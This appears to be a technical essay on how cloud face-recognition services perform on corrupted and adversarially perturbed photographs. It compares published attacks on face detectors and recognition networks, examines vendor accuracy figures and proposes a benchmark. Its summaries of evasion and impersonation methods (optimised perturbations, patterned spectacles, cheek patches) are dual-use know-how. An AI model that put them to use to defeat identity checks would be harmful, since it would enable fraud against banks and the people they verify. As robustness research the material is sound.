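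Lowering f means raising the match threshold, so a smaller perturbation can make a correct match fail. Kim and colleagues estimated that one false match in a million corresponds to a cosine threshold of about 0.52, or an angle of 59°. At that threshold, the pair at 46° would fail after a turn of 13° instead of 27°. A pair that started at a cosine of 0.5, perhaps because one photograph was old or dark, would fail without any perturbation.

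Treating the comparisons as independent is a simplification, because the same probe takes part in all 10,000. A person with a common type of face may produce several false matches in one search. False alarms then cluster in fewer searches than the formula implies, so the vendor could use a somewhat lower threshold, though it would still rise with the size of the gallery.

Rank-1 tests avoid this problem because they use no threshold, and the best score among strangers rises only slowly as the gallery grows. If face embeddings were random directions in 512 dimensions, that score would be about 0.17 for 10,000 strangers and about 0.21 for a million. Embeddings of real faces are closer together, but slow growth is consistent with LowKey's test, in which Rekognition ranked the right person first for 93.7% of clean probes despite a million extra photographs. The gallery argument is therefore strongest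 for searches that must return nobody when the person is not enrolled.

### Where three Chinese services failed

A tester has to count missed faces and wrong matches separately on the same images to find out which step fails in practice. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this in *OODFace* for Aliyun, Tencent and iFLYTEK, another Chinese company that sells face recognition. They took the standard 6,000 pairs of LFW photographs, used MTCNN to crop and align the faces, and applied 20 corruptions at five levels of severity. Most of the corruptions resemble those in ImageNet-C, but others include random occlusion, in which ellipses cover 5% to 25% of the image.

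The services often detected no face in altered images. Kang and colleagues recorded these rejections, then measured verification accuracy on the remaining cases. None of the three services rejected any unaltered cases, and their accuracies on those cases were 99.7% for Aliyun, 98.0% for iFLYTEK and 99.8% for Tencent.

| Corruption | | Aliyun | iFLYTEK | Tencent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Rejected | 90.0% | 71.8% | 48.9% |
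| | Accuracy on the rest | 99.2% | 91.7% | 95.9% |
| Fog | Rejected | 44.3% | 7.4% | 17.1% |
| | Accuracy on the rest | 99.2% | 92.2% | 97.6% |
| Random occlusion | Rejected | 39.9% | 29.5% | 40.4% |
| | Accuracy on the rest | 97.9% | 86.9% | 98.8% |
| Defocus blur | Rejected | 9.6% | 1.2% | 5.6% |
| | Accuracy on the rest | 98.6% | 88.6% | 96.8% |
| Average of all 20 | Rejected | 35.3% | 25.7% | 19.9% |
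| | Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 69.7% | 78.6% |

Overall accuracy is the share of cases accepted multiplied by the accuracy on those cases, much like d × m. On this breakdown, rejections account for 89% of iFLYTEK's lost accuracy, 94% of Tencent's and more than 99% of Aliyun's. Under these corruptions, the services failed mostly because they did not find a usable face. When they found one, they usually judged the pair correctly.

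The scoring somewhat exaggerates how much of the loss comes from rejections. It treats every rejection as an error, even when the two photographs show different people and a door system that found no face would rightly stay locked. If a rejection counted as "no match" instead, rejections would lower the score by about half as much, but they would still account for about 80% of iFLYTEK's loss and more for the other two. Verification accuracy can also conceal missed matches, because it includes pairs of strangers correctly judged not to match. For Tencent under Gaussian noise, however, an accuracy of 95.9% means that the service missed at most about 8% of the same-person pairs it accepted, assuming that half of the accepted pairs showed the same person, whereas it rejected 49% of cases outright.

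Kang and colleagues describe Tencent's 48.9% rejection rate as a share of images. But they corrupted the whole dataset, so each pair probably contained two noisy photographs, and either could have caused the rejection. If the detector failed independently on each photograph, a 48.9% rejection rate for pairs would mean it missed about 28% of individual images.

The accepted cases were probably also easier, so the high accuracy on them doesn't show how the recognition networks would have handled the rest. Kang and colleagues also gave the corrupted faces directly to 19 public networks, with no detector to reject any. Under Gaussian noise, an ArcFace network was still 93.2% accurate on all the cases, including the kind that Aliyun rejected nine times out of ten. Many rejected faces must therefore have contained enough information for a match. But the weakest network, SphereFace, was only 73.1%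 accurate, and the public networks had an advantage that no service gets, because the faces were aligned before the noise was added.

Accuracy on clean photographs poorly predicted a public network's accuracy on corrupted ones. TopoFR scored 99.8% on clean faces and averaged 92.5% over the 20 corruptions, while ArcFace scored 99.5% and 95.2%. MobileFace, a network with 1.2 million parameters, averaged slightly better than a ResNet with 40 million.

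Blur produced the pattern that the argument about fine detail predicts, at least at iFLYTEK. The service rejected only 1.2% of the defocused cases, but its accuracy on the rest fell by more than nine points. The averages across all 20 corruptions hide this pattern because five of the corruptions were kinds of noise, and those five caused between 64% and 75% of each service's rejections. In a test with more blur and less noise, matching would have accounted for a larger share of the failures.

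The fog results suggest that vendors partly choose whether failures occur at detection or identification. Aliyun rejected 44% of the foggy cases and was almost perfect on the rest. iFLYTEK rejected only 7% and made more recognition errors, yet its overall accuracy was 30 points higher. A high detection threshold or an image-quality check turns potential recognition errors into missed faces. Depending on these settings, either step could appear weaker, even with the same photographs and recognition network.

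### Attacks aimed at the detector

Corruptions target neither detection nor recognition, whereas most of the attacks that defeated commercial recognition, including ReFace and Face-Off, targeted only the recognition network. If faces remain detectable in tests of these attacks, that is little evidence of how a detector would respond to a perturbation designed for it.

Bose and Aarabi trained a network to produce perturbations against a Faster R-CNN face detector. For a perturbation δ, the training minimised

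‖δ‖² + λ Σ max(0, face score − background score),

where the sum runs over the candidate boxes and λ sets how much detection matters compared with the size of the change. The sum is zero only when no box looks more like a face than like background, so the perturbation has to defeat all of them together. (The published formula has the two scores the other way round, which would reward detection and is presumably a misprint.)

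They tested the result on 600 cropped photographs from 300-W, a collection usually used to evaluate landmark detection.

| Detection threshold | Faces found in original photographs | Faces found in altered photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 599 | 8 |
| 0.7 | 597 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 563 | 0 |

The redundancy of the boxes gave almost no protection, and lowering the detection threshold to 0.5 recovered only a handful of faces. Saving the altered photographs as JPEGs at a typical quality of 75% raised the share of faces found from 0.5% to 5%, but much stronger compression restored most detections.

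Bose and Aarabi trained their attack with access to the detector, so it should be compared with an attack on a recognition network under the same conditions. When ReFace attacked the network it had trained against, rank-1 accuracy fell from 84.4% to 0.0%. With full access, researchers could defeat either detection or identification almost completely. The two experiments don't show which step needs the smaller change, because Bose and Aarabi penalised the length of the perturbation while ReFace capped the change to each value. Bose and Aarabi's main result also didn't involve transfer to a detector that wasn't used in training, which an attack on a cloud service would require.

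Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) attacked both face detection and recognition in *Accessorize to a Crime*. They printed patterned spectacle frames and wore them in front of a camera. Against recognition networks whose internals they knew, all three wearers avoided recognition at least 80% of the time. Two of them passed for a specific other person about 88% of the time, and the third did so 16% of the time. The group also demonstrated impersonation on a commercial recognition system without knowing its internals, and used similar techniques to evade the Viola–Jones detector. However, that detector relies on simple hand-designed features, so comparing it with a deep recognition network would reveal little about current services.

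*Got My "Invisibility" Patch* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested printed cheek patches on closed face detectors. The researchers designed the patches using several public detectors, choosing patterns that drew the detectors' attention away from the face. Seventeen people wore the patches in front of four smartphones, a laptop and a surveillance camera, whose face detection software the researchers could not inspect. Ma and colleagues report that the patches disabled detection on these systems. They attribute another group's low success in an earlier attempt to poor transfer from the public detector to the closed ones.

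Attacks on detectors can therefore transfer, as attacks on recognition networks do. But a patch can change the pixels it covers by any amount, while ReFace limits how much each pixel changes. A phone's detector also has to run quickly on limited hardware, whereas a cloud vendor can run a larger network. The experiment doesn't show whether a barely visible perturbation would hide a face from Amazon's or Microsoft's detector.

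### Testing one part at a time

Comparing two steps fairly means changing one part of a system while keeping the others fixed. *FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues) did this within the recognition step, varying what the attacker knew about a recognition network and measuring how often people avoided recognition. The table shows results for two networks that could recognise only the 100 people in their training data. PGD could change each pixel value by up to 8 levels, and the stickers could be any colour and covered about 20% of the image.

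| Attacker knows | FaceNet, PGD | FaceNet, stickers | ArcFace101, PGD | ArcFace101, stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 83% | 1% | 81% | 4% |
| Training data | 83% | 1% | 78% | 4% |
| Architecture | 100% | 92% | 86% | 8% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 96% | 95% |

Knowing the architecture helped much more than knowing the training data, especially with stickers on FaceNet. The same may well be true of detectors. If so, detection could appear more robust than identification only because the tester's public detectors are less similar to the service's detector than the public recognition networks are to its recognition network.

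Tong and colleagues also tested networks that, like cloud services, compare embeddings and can handle people outside their training data. They conclude that attacks transfer better to these networks than to ones that pick a name from a list of 100. Stickers fooled FaceNet 13% of the time when it compared embeddings and 1% of the time when it picked from the list. But PGD, which makes small changes to every pixel, succeeded less often against the embedding version (55% compared with 83%), so the conclusion does not hold for that kind of change. Success is also defined differently for the two types of network, because those that compare embeddings apply a match threshold.

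Tong and colleagues did not vary the detector. They used MTCNN to align the faces in advance for the embedding networks. Croft and colleagues varied the detector but counted failed matches, not missed faces. They found that the crop affected how often matching failed, so the simple product d × m hides an interaction between the two steps. They reduced this effect by averaging the attack over nine versions of the preprocessing, five with crops from different detectors and four with different resizing. For LowKey images made with MTCNN, this raised the success rate against a system that used OpenCV's detector from 66% to 90%.

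### An experiment that would measure the gap

Published figures for detection and identification are not directly comparable. Dooley's average precision, for example, falls when a detected box shifts slightly, while a match rate counts people. The tests also differ in their photographs, services, dates and sizes of perturbation. Amazon Rekognition would be a practical service for a test that removes these differences, because it offers detection and comparison as separate functions and doesn't require the approval that Microsoft requires for verification.

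A tester could take 1,000 people with two photographs each, leave one photograph of each person alone and make four versions of the other:

- one with random noise
- one optimised to hide the face from several public detectors
- one optimised to prevent a match on several public recognition networks, taking alignment and different crops into account
- one optimised against both steps together

All four would have the same limit on the change to each pixel value, and the tester would repeat them at limits of 4, 8, 16 and 32 levels. With the unaltered photographs, that makes 17,000 files. The tester would send each file to the detection function once and to the comparison function twice, once with the other photograph of the same person and once with a photograph of a stranger. At 25 calls a second, the lowest rate limit that Kaznacheev and colleagues list for Amazon's image functions, the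 51,000 calls would take 34 minutes. Amazon would be unlikely to replace the model partway through a test that finished within a day.

For each set of files, the tester would report the share of faces detected, the share of detected faces matched at a fixed threshold, and the product of the two. The most useful results would be the perturbation size at which half the faces go undetected when the detector is the target, and the size at which half the detected faces go unmatched when the recognition network is the target, both measured in brightness levels. With 1,000 people, a rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about three percentage points.

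Poor surrogates could still distort the comparison. To check for this, the tester would also try the images on public detectors and recognition networks that were not used in the optimisation. If the attacks transferred equally well among public models of both kinds, but fooled Amazon's recognition network and not its detector, the detector would probably be more robust. Repeating the test on a fully public system would avoid relying on transfer, because the tester could attack both networks directly.

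If half the faces went undetected at 8 levels of perturbation, that would suggest detection seems robust largely because researchers have usually attacked recognition instead. If it took 32 levels to hide the faces but only 8 to make matches fail, that would support the argument that detection is harder to defeat because an attacker must suppress many candidate boxes. Testing the random-noise files would show whether the same ranking holds without an attacker, which the results from Aliyun, iFLYTEK and Tencent give reason to doubt.

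## What vendors' accuracy figures say about perturbed faces

A customer choosing a face service will probably see the vendor's figures before any independent test. None of the main vendor documents gives an error rate for photographs altered to mislead the software. These documents are AWS's *Rekognition face matching*, which describes the version current on 30 October 2024; Microsoft's *Characteristics, limitations, and best practices for improving accuracy*; and Face++'s product page, *Face Comparing (1:1)*. Google has no match accuracy to publish because Cloud Vision only detects faces.

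| | Amazon Rekognition | Azure Face | Face++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published figures | Match and non-match rates at a threshold of 95 | Expected false match rates at nine thresholds | None on the product page |
| Images or conditions | High quality, well lit, no blur or occlusion | An unnamed dataset | Lighting, age, makeup, accessories, poor ID photos |
| Deliberate deception | A warning that users may try to fool the system | Advice on attacks at the camera | Advice to consider "attack exposure" |

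### What Amazon's 99.97% measures

The accuracy figures in AWS's document come from iBeta, a testing laboratory, which compared faces at a similarity threshold of 95 and reported results for six groups of people, defined by skin tone and gender. In any group, Rekognition failed to match at most 0.02815% of same-person pairs (the false non-match rate) and wrongly matched at most 0.00012% of different-person pairs (the false match rate). AWS doesn't give the number of people or pairs, so readers can't calculate a margin of error.

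Error rates can be far higher on other photographs, even unaltered ones. In the ReFace test, Amazon missed 9% of the unaltered same-person pairs, about 320 times the highest rate iBeta found. The ReFace threshold was apparently only 50, which should have made missed matches rarer, so the difference must come from the photographs, and perhaps also from a newer model in iBeta's test.

AWS gives 95 as an example threshold for checking someone's identity and 80 for finding people in films or photo albums. On the same images, Rekognition would miss no more genuine matches at 80 than at 95, but it could accept more strangers. iBeta's figures therefore set an upper limit on missed matches at 80, but not on strangers accepted.

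A very low false match rate can still produce many wrong names in a search. In 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Rekognition to search 25,000 arrest photographs for the 535 members of the US Congress. It falsely matched 28 members to people in the photographs, which is 5.2% of the members but only about two false matches per million comparisons. Amazon replied that the default confidence threshold of 80% suits general use but not public safety, for which it recommended 99% (excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*, 2018).

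AWS says that Rekognition's score should ignore variation in features including lighting, head pose, focus, resolution, occlusion, facial expression and makeup, all of which occur in ordinary photographs. It says that it trains for robustness on large datasets with many kinds of variation, but that no system can be both very sensitive to the differences between identical twins and very insensitive to makeup. The same trade-off probably helps an attacker, who can compute a perturbation that exploits a network's sensitivity to tiny differences between people.

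AWS expects some people to try to fool an identity check, and suggests that customers check submitted images by hand or require a high score. It also excludes images too blurry or grainy for a person to recognise the face. That exclusion would cover the strongest noise in the *Two-Face* audit, which people could not see through either, but not ReFace's changes of about 8 brightness levels.

### Microsoft's expected false match rates

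Microsoft gives no general accuracy figure for Azure Face because the service is only one part of a customer's system, and the camera, the lighting and the people who interpret the results also affect accuracy. It does publish the false match rates it expects at each threshold. They follow a simple rule, where τ is the threshold:

false match rate = 10^(−10τ).

Each increase of 0.1 in the threshold makes false matches ten times rarer. At the default of 0.5, the expected rate is 1 in 100,000, so a search of a million enrolled people would produce about ten false matches on average. To keep the average to one per 100 such searches, the customer would need a threshold of 0.8.

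Microsoft calls the false match rates in the table theoretical and warns that real rates may differ. Their regular pattern suggests that Microsoft designed the score scale to produce them. The highest threshold, 0.9, has an expected rate of 1 in a billion. Confirming that rate directly would take about three billion independent pairs of images of different people, with no false matches.

The table applies to the recognition_03 model, although Microsoft advises customers to use the latest one, recognition_04. It also leaves out false non-matches, in which the service fails to recognise a genuine user. Most photo-protection tools try to cause this error, but customers have no published baseline for how often Azure makes it, even with clean photographs.

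In the independent ReFace test, Azure wrongly accepted about five of 500 unaltered pairs of photographs of different people at a threshold of 0.5. That is about a thousand times the average of 0.005 expected from the table. The test may have used a different recognition model, or some photographs may have been labeled with the wrong names. Wrong names are a less likely explanation if both services received the same pairs, because Amazon accepted none of its 500.

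### Checking a documented rate on Face++

Face++ returns reference thresholds with its comparison scores and documents a false match rate for each threshold. Parlayıcı and colleagues tested the threshold with a documented rate of 0.1% on 300 pairs of unaltered portraits of different people. Five pairs falsely matched, a rate of 1.7% (95% confidence interval 0.5% to 3.8%).

At the documented rate, 300 pairs would produce 0.3 false matches on average. If the pairs were independent, five or more false matches would occur by chance in only about one in 65,000 tests of this size, so chance alone is a poor explanation. But the pairs may not have been independent. If several shared a portrait, one face that resembles many others could account for more than one false match, and the true interval would be wider.

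Different images could explain part of the gap even if Face++ measured correctly. A false match rate depends on the threshold, the faces it is applied to and how those faces were prepared. On three public networks, Parlayıcı and colleagues set thresholds that produced 1% false matches on aligned crops. The same thresholds produced between 2.6% and 8.9% on faces cropped to a detector's box without alignment. Face++ aligns faces itself, so a lack of alignment can't explain its result, but the choice of people in the photographs could. Two people of similar age and appearance match falsely more often than two people chosen at random from a varied population. If the group drew the pairs from FFHQ, its main collection, some may also have shown children, for whom Microsoft says face recognition is generally less accurate.

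FFHQ has no identity labels, so two portraits treated as different people could show the same person. This is unlikely if the group used the same 300 pairs in its Rekognition test, where no pair scored above 10 out of 100. Two photographs of one person would normally score far higher.

The Rekognition test can't confirm iBeta's figures because it is too small to rule out a false match rate about 10,000 times the highest one iBeta found.

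Zhong and Deng tested their impersonation attack on Face++ at a threshold with a documented false match rate of 0.1%. If the true rate were 1.7%, it would account for little of the success of a strong attack like theirs, but for more than half the success of a weak attack that works 3% of the time.

Face++ advises businesses to test its reference thresholds with their own users and capture conditions, and to consider their exposure to attacks. The 2026 check supports this advice. However, a test that uses only ordinary photographs measures only how often strangers match by accident.

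### NIST's tests and the cloud product

AWS describes the laboratory iBeta as accredited by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Accreditation means that NIST considers a laboratory competent to run certain tests, but NIST did not produce iBeta's result.

NIST evaluates one-to-one and one-to-many recognition. Developers submit compiled software, and NIST runs it on photographs that it does not release, such as visa photographs and police portraits. The comparison between submitted programs is fair because they all process the same images. But NIST does not send the images to the vendors' cloud services, and vendors do not have to sell the programs they submit. A good NIST result is therefore weak evidence about a vendor's cloud product unless the vendor states that the two models are the same. Microsoft also cautions that accuracy in public benchmark competitions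 will differ from accuracy in a deployed system.

NIST tests some kinds of deception separately. Its presentation-attack evaluation measures whether software can tell from an image that someone held up a photograph or wore a mask. Its morphing evaluation covers portraits that blend two people's faces, which could let both people use one passport. Neither evaluation measures resistance to changes optimised against a recognition network, so a vendor's software could do well in both and still fail to recognise a face in a photograph with a small computed perturbation.

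### Average accuracy and worst-case accuracy

Vendors and NIST measure accuracy on natural photographs, meaning ones that nobody altered to mislead the software. Kim and colleagues make the same observation about deep learning in general. Write correct(x) = 1 if the service makes the right decision about photograph x and 0 if it doesn't. Natural accuracy is the average over photographs:

A₀ = E[correct(x)].

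Robust accuracy also depends on how much an attacker may change each photograph. For a limit ρ, it counts a photograph as correct only if the service gets every permitted version right:

A(ρ) = E[min correct(x + δ)], with the minimum over all changes δ of size at most ρ.

Robust accuracy, A(ρ), can never exceed natural accuracy, A₀, because the permitted changes include leaving the photograph as it is. A service that recognises 95% of people in clean photographs could therefore have a robust accuracy anywhere from 0% to 95% on the same photographs.

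Two services can be equally accurate on unperturbed images but differ in how well they withstand an attack. Suppose both use a match threshold of 0.5, and the first gives every same-person pair a score of 0.9 while the second gives every pair 0.55. Both are 100% accurate on these pairs. If an attacker can lower any score by 0.3, the first service still accepts every pair, with a score of 0.6, and the second rejects every pair, with a score of 0.25. Publishing the average scores wouldn't show which service is more robust either, because the attacker might be able to lower the first service's scores by 0.6 and the second's by only 0.02.

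An attack adds information, but only in one direction. Let A_attack be the accuracy on the images that a particular attack produces within the limit. The attack may have missed a more harmful change, so

A(ρ) ≤ min(A₀, A_attack).

Testing a service with attacks can lower the maximum possible robust accuracy but cannot raise the minimum, even when the attacks fail. When the group in Istanbul took alignment into account, for example, the share of altered portraits that Rekognition still matched fell from 92% to 46%. This halved the estimated maximum, even though the service itself may not have changed.

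Testing with several attacks can set a lower upper limit on robust accuracy than any one attack does. Suppose that 40 of 100 photographs survive one attack, 50 survive another, and only 25 survive both. Robust accuracy on those photographs is then at most 25%, because an attacker could choose whichever attack works on each one. Accuracy under random noise is also only an upper limit, because random noise is rarely the most harmful change of its size.

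Guaranteeing a minimum accuracy would require a mathematical limit on how far a perturbation can move the score. If no permitted change could lower a score by more than 0.2, for example, every same-person pair scoring at least 0.7 would still meet a threshold of 0.5. Deriving such a limit requires access to the network or a defence designed to provide one, and none of the vendor documents discussed here gives such a limit.

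A published false match rate of 1 in 100,000 applies to strangers who make no effort to resemble the account holder, whom biometrics researchers call zero-effort impostors. The rate for an attacker who can choose the best permitted change to the image is at least as high, and could be close to 100%.

These inequalities hold only when the photographs, service and threshold stay the same. Amazon accepted 30.2% of altered pairs in the ReFace test, but that figure is not an upper limit for iBeta's cleaner images, because the same perturbation might work less well on them. Nobody has published a test of this.

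### What the vendors can say in reply

In 2019, Amazon objected to an audit of its facial analysis function, which estimates attributes such as gender. Amazon argued that the researchers had wrongly used facial analysis as a proxy for facial recognition, a separate tool (excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Thoughts on recent research paper and associated article on Amazon Rekognition*).

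Amazon's technical point is correct. The wrong gender labels in the *Two-Face* audit, for example, are weak evidence of whether CompareFaces would have matched the same portraits. Likewise, a high match rate on passport-style photographs is weak evidence of how well a service labels gender or detects faces in noisy pictures. Amazon also wrote that the audit did not reflect its own extensive testing, but the excerpt contains no results from it.

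Many researchers used photographs below the recommended quality, and vendors could also object to that. For best performance, Microsoft recommends faces of at least 200 by 200 pixels, with 100 pixels between the eyes, and the faces in CelebSet and LFW are smaller. Better photographs would not solve the problem by themselves, though, because LowKey defeated Azure even on full-size photographs after enough optimisation steps. Microsoft's image-quality check covers lighting, blur, occlusion and head angle, and a faint perturbation need not affect any of these.

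Amazon's threshold advice is a reasonable response to accidental false matches. In the 2019 reply, it again recommended a threshold of at least 99 for law enforcement, with a match used only as one piece of evidence in a human decision. AWS also warns that a similarity of 99% does not guarantee a match. The advice is less helpful against someone who can see the scores. The Hanyang group's 2026 attack matched 92.8% of its LFW targets at a threshold of 99, so it would have matched at least that share at AWS's suggested threshold of 95.

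AWS's *CompareFaces* recommends human review for decisions that affect a person's rights, privacy or access to services, and Microsoft advises against using Azure Face where neither a person nor a second verification method is available. A reviewer may catch an obvious impostor, but someone who evades a search may never appear on the reviewer's list. LowKey kept the right person out of Rekognition's 50 closest matches almost every time, which would have left a reviewer with no correct candidate to choose.

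AWS suggests comparing a face with several photographs of the same person to reduce missed matches. This makes recognition harder to evade, but it also gives an impostor more chances to match. If each comparison has a false match rate f, comparing with k photographs and accepting any match raises the rate to at most kf. With five photographs, a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 could rise to as much as 1 in 20,000.

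Microsoft and Amazon also sell liveness checks. In laboratory tests, Amazon's accepted none of 750 attacks (Borgstrom, 2023, *Amazon Rekognition PAD Level 2 Confirmation Letter*), and Microsoft's accepted none of 330 (iBeta, 2025, *Microsoft PAD Retest Confirmation Letter*). The attacks were fakes shown to a camera, so the tests do not measure how the recognition services handle altered image files sent to them directly.

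Microsoft also recommends that applications allow only a few liveness attempts per session, and lets them attach a random identifier to each user's attempts so that its abuse monitoring can block repeated failures. For uses such as bank transactions, it recommends a second form of identification. Suppose an attacker's face image passes 90% of the time, but the attacker can obtain the code sent to the customer's phone only 1% of the time. If the two are independent, the whole attack succeeds 0.9% of the time, and almost all of the protection comes from the code.

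Microsoft is right that it cannot predict the accuracy of every customer's system, but a vendor could still publish its results on a fixed set of perturbed images such as TALFW, with the model version and threshold. Customers could compare that figure with the one for clean photographs, though it would not prove that the service was robust. For now, vendors leave most of the testing to their customers. AWS recommends that customers retest periodically, because their images or the service may change.

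### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets separate requirements for accuracy and resistance to attack. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The systems must also resist outsiders' attempts to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to "adversarial examples", which are inputs designed to make a model err. The article sets no minimum accuracy on perturbed inputs and does not specify which perturbations a provider must test.

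These duties do not cover every face service. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance. This category excludes systems whose sole purpose is to verify that people are who they claim to be. Article 15 could therefore apply to a camera network that searches a gallery for passers-by, but not, on this ground, to a bank's one-to-one selfie check.

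The duties for the listed high-risk uses, including biometric ones, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. From that date, a company that builds a high-risk identification system on a cloud service will have to meet Article 15 for the whole system, although it cannot inspect the recognition network. The Act requires the company and its supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access needed to comply.
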